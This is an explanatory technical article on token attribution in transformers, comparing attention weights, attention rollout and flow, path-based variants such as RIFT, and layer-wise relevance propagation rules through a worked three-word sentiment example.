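# Attribution for transformers with signed contributions and residual connections, compared with attention rollout and layer-wise relevance propagation

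## Token attribution in a transformer: the basic terms and a worked example

Token attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models and many image classifiers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a text and small square patches in an image. An attribution method scores each token by how much it contributed to one number the model computed, such as a film-review classifier's score for "positive" on a particular review. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) calls the scores signed if they distinguish tokens that raised the number from tokens that lowered it.

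*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives a formal definition of attribution that fits any network, not only transformers. For a network with inputs x₁ to x_N and several outputs, the attribution for a chosen target output is a list of N contributions to it, one per input. Heatmaps usually show positive contributions in red and negative ones, which suppress the output, in blue.

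People want attributions mostly for practical reasons. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) mentions debugging and checking that a model is fair. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) aims to identify which retrieved facts a system used in its answer, for systems that look up documents before answering. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) aims to identify the words that counted against a response as well as those that supported it, because people now rely on language models for decisions.

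*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses "attribution" only for splitting one prediction into a number per input feature. "Explanation" is broader, since an explanation might also be a rule or a comparison with a similar case. The paper also distinguishes attribution from causal effect, which is how the prediction would change if somebody intervened on the input. The two often differ, even in very small examples.

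### The parts of a transformer

Each token enters the model as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), uses 512 numbers per token. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applies the design to images. The model cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and adds one extra learned vector, the class token, which doesn't represent any part of the image. After the last layer, the classifier computes its decision from the class token's vector alone. Models that generate text don't need a class token because they predict the next token from the vector at the last position.

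Attention moves information between positions. From each token's vector, an attention head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every token j, divides by the square root of the key length d, and passes the results through the softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights summing to one. The head's output is the sum of the values under those weights:

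output_i = Σ_j a_ij · v_j, where a_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d)

A layer runs several heads side by side and combines their outputs with a linear map. A feed-forward layer (two linear maps with a non-linear function between them) then processes each position separately.

The output of these steps does not replace the token's vector. The model adds it to the vector that went in, and this addition is the residual connection, or skip connection. There is also layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and rescales the result with learned factors. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after each addition; Dosovitskiy and colleagues normalise before each step, as do the language models that *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) covers. In that later order, one layer is

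x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(Norm(x′))

Since nothing overwrites x, the vector at any position is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added to it. This sum is usually called the residual stream, and the view goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A last linear map turns the final vector into logits, the raw scores for each class or possible next token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Each logit is thus a dot product between the final vector and a weight vector for that class or token. Because the final vector is a sum, the logit is also a sum once the scale of the last normalisation is fixed, and each term in the vector contributes its own share to the logit.

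### Three words and a logit

Suppose a classifier with one layer, one attention head, no normalisation and no feed-forward layer reads a review made up of the words "good", "and" and "awful". The class token attends to the three words with weights 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and to itself with weight 0, which a real softmax can only approach. Each value vector affects the "positive" logit only through its dot product with that class's weight vector. For the three words, these products are +2, 0 and −3. The class token's own vector adds 0.5 to the logit through the residual connection.

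| Source | Attention weight | Counts toward the logit | Signed contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.5 | +2 | +1.0 |
| "and" | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| "awful" | 0.4 | −3 | −1.2 |
| class token, through the residual connection | none | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Logit for "positive" | | | 0.3 |

With a cut-off at zero, the review comes out as positive, if only just.

The two words have contributions of opposite sign, and the word with the smaller attention weight has the larger effect. The weights alone, 0.5 and 0.4, would suggest that the words are about equally important. They also leave out the residual connection, shown in the fourth row. The contributions through attention sum to 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, which would make the review negative, but the residual connection adds 0.5 and makes the result positive.

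The signed contributions add up to the logit exactly, but they do not predict the effect of deleting "awful" from the review. The softmax would then spread its weight over the other two words, raising the weight on "good" to 0.83 and the logit to about 2.17. The logit would rise by 1.87, not by the 1.2 that "awful" subtracted, because −1.2 is calculated with the original attention weights and deleting the word changes them.

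### Gradient × input

Contributions can't be read off directly in a deep network, and the simplest general method for computing signed scores is gradient × input. The gradient is the derivative of the target score with respect to each input value, or how fast the score would change if that value changed slightly. The gradient alone is not a contribution, because if a function multiplies two inputs, for example, the derivative with respect to each input is the value of the other. According to *Neural Network Attributions* (2019), gradients are suited to determining what a perturbation would do, but not which input was responsible for the output.

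Multiplying the derivative by the input gives

R_i = x_i · ∂S/∂x_i

and for a token, whose vector has many entries, one adds up the products over the entries. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) credits the method to Shrikumar and colleagues and treats it as a comparison between the actual input and an input of zero.

Gradient × input gives the correct scores for the three-word review, provided that the attention weights are treated as constants. The logit's derivative with respect to the value of "awful" is then 0.4, and 0.4 × (−3) = −1.2. The other rows are also correct. In a real transformer, however, the token's vector also produces its key, so changing the token changes the weights too. If the weights are treated as inputs alongside the values, gradient × input counts each product twice, once for the weight and once for the value, and the scores add up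 to 0.1 instead of 0.3. Much of the work on transformer attribution concerns how to handle such products.

### The case against reading attention weights as explanations

Attention weights are a tempting measure of attribution because the model already computes them. "Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al.) suggested that self-attention might make models more interpretable, and plots of the weights became a common way to show which tokens a model attends to.

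*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) is the best-known criticism of using attention weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither expectation held reliably in their models for text classification, question answering and inference. The rank correlation between attention and gradients (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) averaged 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In one negative review the attention fell on "waste", but they could construct weights that fell mainly on "was" and left the output unchanged at 0.01.

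We can easily do the same to the three-word review. With weights of 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08, "and" gets nearly all of the weight, but the logit is still 0.04 − 0.24 + 0.5 = 0.3.

This second argument proves less than it seems to, because swapping the weights also changes the signed contributions. The argument therefore counts against any score that depends on the weights, and the swapped weights are not the ones the model computed. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied, roughly, that such results do not completely rule out attention as explanation, though they too managed to train models with alternative weights in one of their tests. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a projection of the weights that is the same for the original and adversarial versions, and changing this projection does change the prediction. This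 supports using the projected matrix as an explanation, but not the raw weights that people plot.

It is also unclear how far the 2019 evidence applies to transformers, because Jain and Wallace mostly tested recurrent networks with a single attention step. In those networks, the vector at each position already mixes in its neighbours before attention is applied. With a simpler encoder that does no such mixing, the correlation on IMDB rose to about 0.65. Transformers are closer to the recurrent networks, where the correlation was lower, since after the first layer every position holds a mixture of tokens. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all layers to try to undo this mixing.

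A more basic objection follows from the formula for attention and doesn't depend on alternative weights. The output is a sum of weights times values, so the weight is only one of two factors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the other factor in BERT, a widely used language model, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT puts very large weights on the separator token, a marker between passages that carries no content. But the vectors those weights multiply are small, and they tend to be smaller when the weight is larger (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancel and little information flows from the separator.

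Newer models show the same pattern in a more extreme form. A token with little content that receives much of the attention is called an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other common language models, the first token often receives the maximum attention in 98% of heads. In the five models covered by *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), the first token's value vector is typically 3 to 10 times smaller than a normal one. Sinks also occur in images. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) examined models that take both images and text. In four of them, at the layer where the effect peaks, sink patches held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output. Gemma-4 is the exception, because its sink patches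 carry values of ordinary size and removing them changes the output. Attention weights alone therefore cannot show how much a heavily weighted background patch contributes, since this may differ greatly between models.

Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector fixes the size of the score but not its sign, as lengths are never negative. In the three-word review it would give 1.0 for "good" and 1.2 for "awful". Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add the missing factor, direction:

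contribution = attention weight × (length of value ÷ length of output) × cosine of the angle between value and output

The cosine is negative for a token that opposes the output. They tested the measure on four language models by setting the values of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero and recording how much worse the models predicted text. Raw attention weights did worst of the four measures they compared, and adding the length of the value and then its direction improved the results. The test excluded sink tokens, where raw attention makes its worst errors, so sinks alone do not explain the ranking.

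Their sign, however, shows whether a token agrees with the output of the attention layer, while the sign in the table shows whether it raises a chosen logit. In the three-word review the attention output is −0.2, so if we treat the vectors as single numbers, "awful" would score +6 and "good" −5.

Attention weights still carry information about token importance, but a reader cannot tell from the weights alone when to trust them. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reports that Serrano and Smith, who were critical of attention weights, found that the most-attended tokens generally influence the output more than the least-attended ones. How attention compares with gradients also varies by model and language. In *ICE* (2026), gradients scored higher than attention on faithfulness for the model LFM2 in French (73.4% to 59.6%), while attention scored slightly higher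 for Qwen in German (82.7% to 80.4%).

An account of attention alone, however accurate, misses what passes through the residual connection, which is usually the larger part. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) splits the output of each attention block into what came from other tokens and what the token kept of itself. Going by attention weights alone, other tokens would account for 97% of the result in BERT-base and 96% in RoBERTa-base, a related model. When the value vectors, residual connection and layer normalisation are included, the figures drop to 19% and 16%. These are shares of vector length, not of any logit, so they measure how much the residual connection carries but not in which direction it affects a decision.

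### Properties that separate the methods

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and they cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. To choose among methods one needs criteria, and for transformers these are the main ones:

- Sign. The scores separate support from opposition, so that "awful" gets −1.2 and not 1.2 or 0.4.
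- Conservation. The scores add up to the target score, here 0.3, with nothing lost or added on the way through the layers.
- Numerical stability. Scores do not explode when large contributions cancel. As shares of the logit, "good" and "awful" already stand at 333% and −400%. Had the class token added 0.21 instead of 0.5, the logit would be 0.01 and the shares 10,000% and −12,000%.
- Class-specificity. A different target class gets a different explanation. The attention weights 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 are the same for every class.
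- Faithfulness. The scores agree with what actually determines the output, which researchers usually check by removing tokens in order of their scores and watching the output change.

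## Attention rollout: what it computes and what it leaves out

Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers into one score per input token. Each layer mixes information from different tokens, so a large weight on position 5 in layer 6 doesn't necessarily mean that the fifth input token mattered. Rollout is meant to correct for this mixing. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, along with a related method called attention flow. Both methods trace attention back to the input using only the attention weights from one forward pass, without gradients.

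### Multiplying the attention matrices

Take the attention weights of one layer, averaged over its heads, and write them as a matrix W in which row i holds the weights that position i puts on every position. Let V be the matrix of token vectors, one row per position. Abnar and Zuidema describe the layer as adding the weighted vectors to the ones already there:

V_new = V + W·V = (W + I)·V

I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and it represents the residual connection. Each row of W sums to one, so each row of W + I sums to two, and they halve it:

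A = 0.5·W + 0.5·I

Rollout is the product of these matrices over all L layers, A_L · … · A_2 · A_1. For a classifier, the class token's row of the product gives the scores of the input tokens.

Halving W + I only makes each row sum to one. Without it, every entry of the product would be 2^L times larger (4,096 times for twelve layers), and the ranking of the tokens would be the same. The assumption that attention and the residual connection count equally comes from the sum W + I.

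In the three-word review, the class token's attention weights are 0 for itself, 0.5 for "good", 0.1 for "and" and 0.4 for "awful". Its row of A is therefore 0.5, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.20.

With more layers, the matrix product becomes a sum over paths from the output position down to the input tokens. At each layer, a path either moves to another position or stays where it is. Its weight is the product of the weights along it, and a token's rollout score is the total weight of all paths that end at that token. Suppose the review passes through two layers in which the class token has the weights above and each word attends only to itself. Two paths lead to "awful". One stays at the class token and then moves to "awful", with weight 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. The other moves to "awful" first and then stays there, with weight 0.20 × 1 = 0.20. The rollout score for "awful" is therefore 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30.

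### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats each weight as a capacity. A token's score is the maximum flow, the largest amount that could pass between the output position and that token without exceeding any capacity. The capacity of a single path is its smallest weight, not the product of its weights. Adding up the capacities of all paths can overstate the flow, because several paths may share a connection.

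| Source | Rollout, one layer | Rollout, two layers | Flow, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| class token | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| "good" | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| "and" | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| "awful" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The flow scores don't sum to one, because each token's score comes from a separate maximum-flow problem. They also tend to separate the important tokens less sharply, as with the class token and "good" here.

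Flow takes much more computation than rollout. For d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give the computational complexity as O(dn²) for rollout and O(d²n⁴) for flow, so doubling the length of the text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. On short prompts about Wikipedia paragraphs, Jin and colleagues measured about 0.1 milliseconds per prompt for rollout and 73 seconds for flow.

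### The experiments of 2020

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer with six layers and eight heads to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the model has to rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". The model was right 96% of the time. To measure how much each word mattered, they replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They compared the resulting ranking of words with the class token's attention scores on 2,000 test sentences.

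At the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. With input gradients as the reference, the correlations were closer together, at 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61 respectively.

This is a large improvement over last-layer attention, but raw attention in the first layer, where each position still holds a single token, already reached 0.69. On this task, rollout through six layers therefore provided little more information than the first layer's weights.

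The result also did not carry over to the larger model tested, DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. On film-review sentences, its last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The test covered only 100 sentences and had no word-replacement reference, so it can't explain why the correlations were so low, but they do make 0.71 a poor guide to how rollout performs on pretrained models.

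### What the formula leaves out

Abnar and Zuidema warned that their approximation depends on many simplifying assumptions. Most of them are visible in the formula A = 0.5·W + 0.5·I.

Averaging gives every head equal weight, whether it spreads its attention evenly or focuses on a single patch. *There is More to Attention* (2025) keeps the heads of a vision transformer separate through the layers and then discards each head's values below a threshold set by that head's mean and spread. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) instead weights the heads by how strongly they attend to visual tokens. Abnar and Zuidema point out that keeping heads separate is also a problem because each layer mixes the outputs of its heads, so the input to a head in layer 4 contains what all the heads in layer 3 produced. They suggest separating the heads only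 in the layer of interest and merging them in the layers below.

Rollout's fixed weight of one half for the residual connection is too small in the models researchers have measured. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the share from other tokens at 19% in BERT-base and calculated that rollout's formula implies 48.6%. The error compounds with depth. If all twelve layers had the average mix, the path that stays at the same position would keep about 8% of the total under the measured share and about 0.03% under rollout's. No other fixed weight would suit all models, since the measured share was 37% in a very small BERT and 15% in BERT-large.

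The derivation also assumes that attention passes the vectors on unchanged. In a real layer, each head multiplies them by its value matrix and the layer multiplies the result by an output matrix, and neither matrix appears in A. Rollout therefore credits an attention sink with its full attention weight even when its value vector is close to zero. Rollout also omits the feed-forward layers, which don't move information between positions but can amplify, erase or reverse what a position has collected.

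The product has no negative entries because W and I have none. Rollout gives "awful" +0.20, although the word lowered the logit by 1.2, and ranks it below "good". If a token in a deep network raises the logit along one path and lowers it along another, the two effects cancel in the model, but rollout adds the paths' nonnegative weights.

Attention rollout does not use the logit. Its scores sum to one whatever the model predicts, and they are the same whether one asks why the review was classified as "positive" or what evidence favored "negative".

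### Adding the target class to attention flow

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, make flow depend on the target class by changing the capacities. In their best version, a connection's capacity is its attention weight times the derivative of the chosen output with respect to that weight. They set negative products to zero and average over the heads. The resulting scores still have no sign, because setting negative products to zero removes the connections that counted against the target.

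They also solve one flow problem for all tokens together. Several solutions often reach the same maximum total while passing different amounts through individual tokens, so a token's score would depend on which solution the software happened to find. The original method avoids this by taking the maximum separately for each token. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a logarithmic penalty that keeps every flow away from its limits, which leaves exactly one solution.

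They tested the method on text classifiers by masking between 10% and 90% of the tokens, starting with those that scored highest. On IMDB film reviews, the probability of the predicted class fell by 0.498 on average, compared with 0.313 for flow with plain attention weights and 0.354 for rollout. On Yelp reviews, two of the eleven older methods did better. The method applies to encoder models, in which every token can attend to every other, and its running time grows with the length of the text.

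Several papers have tried to justify flow scores as Shapley values, which in game theory credit each player with the average of what they add to every possible group. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued in 2021 that attention flows are Shapley values. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, objected that the flows from two tokens may share limited capacity in a later layer, so what one token adds depends on whether the other is already in the group. Their own proof, which they call trivial, defines a group's payoff as the sum of its members' separate flows, so the result is true almost by definition. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's proof also adds up fixed flows. The Shapley property therefore follows from how these papers define the game, and it gives no reason to think that the scores match what the model computed.

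### The bias toward early tokens in decoders

Abnar and Zuidema tested only encoders, but they warned that both methods would favour the first tokens of the input in a decoder. A decoder's causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and to earlier positions, so a path through the layers can only stay where it is or move toward the start. Once a path reaches the first token, it can't leave, so more of the total ends up there as the number of layers grows.

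Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that, without residual connections, the product of the attention matrices puts all its weight on the first token as the number of layers grows. This holds for any input text, provided the model's weight matrices stay within certain bounds. Letting each token attend only to a window of recent tokens slows the process but does not stop it.

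*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives an exact formula for the simplest case, in which every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. If x is a token's position as a fraction of the text and H is the number of layers, its influence on the last position, relative to an even spread, is

ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

This equals 1 everywhere with one layer, but with only three layers it is 10.6 for a token 1% of the way into the text and 0.24 for one in the middle.

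Residual connections hold some of the weight back, but rollout's fixed half is not enough to prevent the collapse. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) proved that any fixed share for attention leads to the same collapse in the limit of infinite depth. They then compared rollout with gradient-based measurements of each position's influence in ten language models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, on three text collections. They defined the distance between two profiles as how far influence would have to shift to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. The average distance was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with the fixed half, and 0.09 with a share measured separately in each layer from the sizes of the vectors. Results were much the same when they used token deletion instead of gradients.

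In three of the shallower models, though, the fixed half came almost as close as the measured share on Wikipedia texts of 2,048 tokens, for example 0.15 against 0.14 in BLOOM-7B. The comparison uses averages over many texts, so it shows how influence depends on position. A rollout that gets this average right could still assign the most influence to the wrong words in a particular prompt.

A user can also correct for position directly. Abnar and Zuidema suggested normalising the scores by the number of tokens each position can attend to. Metzger and colleagues worked out such a correction for attention flow, designed to give all positions the same score when all attention weights are equal.

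### Following only the best path

In their work on RIFT, Jin and colleagues trace the bias toward early tokens to the number of paths that reach each token. In a 28-layer decoder, 28 paths lead from the last position to the token just before it, and about 3 × 10²⁷ lead to a token 100 positions back. If all connections were equally strong, rollout and flow would both rank tokens in order of position, with the earliest first.

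RIFT scores a token by its single best path. It uses rollout's matrices, but treats 1 divided by each weight as an electrical resistance and adds the resistances along each path. The score is 1 divided by the smallest total. In the two-layer review, the paths to "awful" have resistances of 1/0.5 + 1/0.20 = 7 and 1/0.20 + 1/1 = 6, so the score is 1/6. One small weight is enough to make a path's resistance high, since a weight of 0.01 adds 100.

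Jin and colleagues tested this on 576 prompts with four models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. They replaced individual tokens and measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed. RIFT's rank correlation with these changes was between 0.52 and 0.68 across nine sets of prompts, while rollout's never exceeded 0.37. Attention flow mostly reflected token position, ranking the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, RIFT ranked the answer word first among twelve candidates in 55 of 64 prompts for one model and 60 of 64 for the other, while rollout did so in at most 13 for either model.

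Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, also avoid summing over all paths. In each layer, they take the strongest head's attention from the output position to each token, then multiply each token's values across the layers. On questions answered by Llama 3.1-8B, this method scored 0.601 for ranking the answer words highly. Rollout scored 0.147, barely above the 0.113 for random scores.

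It is unclear why one path should predict influence better than all paths together. Jin and colleagues hypothesise that content travels along a few strong routes, through heads specialised in copying. They used prompts of at most 307 tokens with one-token answers, and did not test versions of rollout corrected for position. Much of RIFT's correlation on the artificial tasks came from separating the relevant records from everything else; among the remaining tokens, the correlation was 0.19 to 0.33. Like rollout, RIFT produces scores that are never negative and do not depend on which answer is being explained.

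### Rollout as a cheap record of routing

Rollout remains popular, especially for images, where there is usually no causal mask. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, argue for it because it uses the matrices that route information in the forward pass, even though the model never averages or multiplies them this way. They deleted the parts of silicon wafer images that each method ranked highest and tracked the model's confidence, where a lower score means a better explanation. Rollout scored 0.211 on a small vision transformer, while Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heatmap method, scored 0.432 to 0.525 on three other networks. But the two methods were tested on different networks, and their order reversed when the deleted parts were blurred instead of blacked out. A method that masks the image at random many times and observes the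 output scored about 0.1, better than all of them.

Leaving out some layers sometimes makes rollout good enough for practical use. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) uses rollout without the noisy early layers to estimate quickly which patches matter to a classifier. This was more accurate than full rollout or last-layer attention, and at least as good as gradient-weighted attention over most of the range of interest. But the first layer was the most informative in the verb-number model, so the layers to leave out probably depend on the model.

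Other authors draw only limited conclusions from the maps. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), on a driving system that detects obstacles with an image model, includes rollout maps only as a sanity check and warns against treating them as faithful explanations. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) uses rollout on photographs that each contain a single labelled bird, where a map of general attention is still informative. It adds a gradient-weighted method to find the regions that contribute to the predicted species.

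## Layer-wise relevance propagation and the conservation of relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from the target score, which attention rollout never uses. The output neuron receives the whole score as its relevance. Each layer then divides the relevance it receives among its inputs, until all of it has reached the pixels or tokens. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) developed LRP for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, two years before the transformer. They defined it by conditions on how relevance is divided, which many formulas satisfy.

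### What conservation guarantees

Write R_i←j for the share of relevance that neuron j passes down to its input i. There are two conditions:

R_j = Σ_i R_i←j

R_i = Σ_j R_i←j

In layer-wise relevance propagation, each neuron passes back exactly the relevance it received, which is the sum of the shares from all the neurons it feeds. The total relevance is therefore the same in every layer, and the input scores sum to the target score. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is stricter than requiring only that the input scores sum to the output, since each layer and each neuron must also conserve relevance.

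Conservation puts the relevance scores in the same unit as the output. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, value it because it lets each score be compared with the size of the output. In the three-word review from the first section, a score of −1.2 for "awful" means that the word contributed −1.2 to the final logit of 0.3. Rollout's score of 0.20 for the same word can't be read as an amount added to or subtracted from the logit.

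But conservation does not guarantee that the scores are right. Bach and colleagues themselves gave a counterexample, a rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The contributions in the review were +1.0 for "good", 0 for "and", −1.2 for "awful" and +0.5 for the class token. This rule gives them 0.11, 0, 0.13 and 0.06, which sum to 0.3 as required, but it makes "awful" the strongest evidence for a positive review. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) adds two cruder examples, one that gives every pixel an equal share and one that gives everything to the first pixel. Infinitely many sets of scores have the same sum, so whether the scores are right depends mostly on the rule for splitting the output.

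### Five rules for a linear layer

In a linear layer, input i contributes z_ij = x_i · w_ij to neuron j, where x_i is the input's value and w_ij is a weight. The neuron adds up these contributions to get z_j, then usually applies a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. That function has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged. The rules differ only in how they divide the neuron's relevance, R_j, among the terms of the sum.

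We can treat the review's logit as a neuron whose inputs all equal 1 and whose weights are the four contributions. Its output and its relevance are both 0.3. The word "and" gets zero relevance under every rule.

| Rule | "good" | "awful" | class token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-rule | +1.00 | −1.20 | +0.50 | 0.30 |
| ε-rule, ε = 0.1 | +0.75 | −0.90 | +0.375 | 0.225 |
| z⁺-rule | +0.20 | 0 | +0.10 | 0.30 |
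| γ-rule, γ = 1 | +0.33 | −0.20 | +0.17 | 0.30 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | +0.40 | −0.30 | +0.20 | 0.30 |

The 0-rule, or basic rule, divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

Negative terms keep their sign and their size relative to the others. The weakness is that relevances can become very large when the denominator, the sum of the contributions, is close to zero. If the contributions sum to 0.01, as in the first section's variant of the review, and the neuron receives a relevance of 0.3, "good" gets +30 and "awful" gets −36.

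The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as z_j:

R_i←j = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

The rule shrinks all terms by the same factor, so negative terms remain. The constant absorbs the difference, which is 0.075 in the table. In the nearly cancelling case, ε = 0.1 reduces the scores to +2.7 and −3.3 but absorbs 91% of the relevance. The rule therefore passes on little of the relevance of neurons whose inputs nearly cancel.

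The z⁺-rule uses only the positive terms:

R_i←j = z_ij⁺ / Σ_i z_ij⁺ · R_j

Here z⁺ is z where z is positive and zero otherwise. The terms in the denominator can no longer cancel, and all relevance is conserved, but "awful" receives none.

The γ-rule is a compromise, from Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It strengthens the positive terms by a factor of 1 + γ before dividing:

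R_i←j = (z_ij + γ · z_ij⁺) / Σ_i (z_ij + γ · z_ij⁺) · R_j

With γ = 0 this is the 0-rule, and as γ grows it approaches the z⁺-rule. Negative terms keep their sign but lose weight.

The αβ-rule divides the positive and negative terms separately:

R_i←j = (α · z_ij⁺ / Σ_i z_ij⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / Σ_i z_ij⁻) · R_j, with α − β = 1

With α = 1 and β = 0, the αβ-rule reduces to the z⁺-rule. With α = 2 and β = 1, the opposing inputs together always get −R_j, however weak they are. If "awful" had lowered the logit by only 0.01, the logit would have been 1.49 and "awful" would have scored −1.49. The sign is right and the total is conserved, but the size of the negative score no longer measures the opposing evidence.

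The sign convention for this rule varies between papers. Bach and colleagues wrote it with a plus sign and α + β = 1, and one of their examples sets α and β to one half. In that version, "awful" would get +0.15.

Even the ranking of the two words therefore depends on the rule. "Awful" has the larger score under the 0-rule and the ε-rule, and "good" has the larger score under the other three.

Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, recommend different rules at different depths of an image network: the 0-rule for the very top layers, the ε-rule for the fully connected layers near the output, and rules that favor positive terms for the convolutional layers below, where the effect of a single pixel is hard to isolate. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest starting with α = 1 and β = 0 in every hidden layer, which leaves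 nothing to tune. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) objects that users have to adjust the constants, or the mix of rules, to each dataset. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares four of the rules on a fixed model to see how much the explanation depends on them.

### Deep Taylor Decomposition

Deep Taylor Decomposition is the usual theoretical justification for these rules. It builds on the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by a straight line. To explain f(x), one picks a root point x̃, a comparison input for which f is zero, and scores each input by

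R_i = (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i, with the derivative taken at x̃

Searching for a good root point for a whole network is slow, and Bach and colleagues warn that it may end at an image that looks the same as the original, which explains nothing. Montavon and colleagues therefore expand each neuron separately, assuming that its relevance is its activation times a constant. An active ReLU neuron is linear in its inputs, so the expansion is exact and they only have to choose the root point.

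Each choice gives a rule, as the review neuron shows. Its inputs for "good", "awful" and the class token are (1, 1, 1).

- With the root point (0, 0, 0), the differences are all 1 and the scores are +1.0, −1.2 and +0.5, as under the 0-rule.
- At (0.8, 1, 0.8) the neuron's sum is also zero. The differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, and the scores are +0.20, 0 and +0.10, as under the z⁺-rule.
- At (0.67, 0.83, 0.67) the scores are those of the γ-rule with γ = 1.

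The z⁺-rule thus compares the review with a version that has 20% less support and the same amount of opposition. "Awful" gets zero relevance because it is the same in both versions.

Montavon and colleagues favored rules whose scores are conservative and never negative, a combination they call consistent. They reasoned that if the model detects no object, the heatmap should be empty rather than contain positive and negative scores that cancel. This approach assumes that no pixel can count against the object. Samek and colleagues, including Montavon, later listed a meaningful sign among the properties they want in an explanation.

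A consistent heatmap can also fail to explain the class. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) observed that the z⁺-rule multiplies together one matrix of non-negative shares per layer. In a deep network, this product approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The chosen class then affects the scale of the heatmap but hardly its pattern. On the image network VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical after rescaling, although each conserved the relevance of its own class.

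In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) proved that, for a ReLU network, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to a form of gradient × input if the root points stay fixed under small changes of the input. If the root points may vary with the input, the theory can justify any explanation. The expansion is valid only if the root points lie in the region where the network has the same gradient as at the actual input. When they tested this in a small random network, only 39% of the root points for the γ-rule with γ = 1 were in that region. The network was untrained, so the figure is a counterexample and not an estimate for real models.

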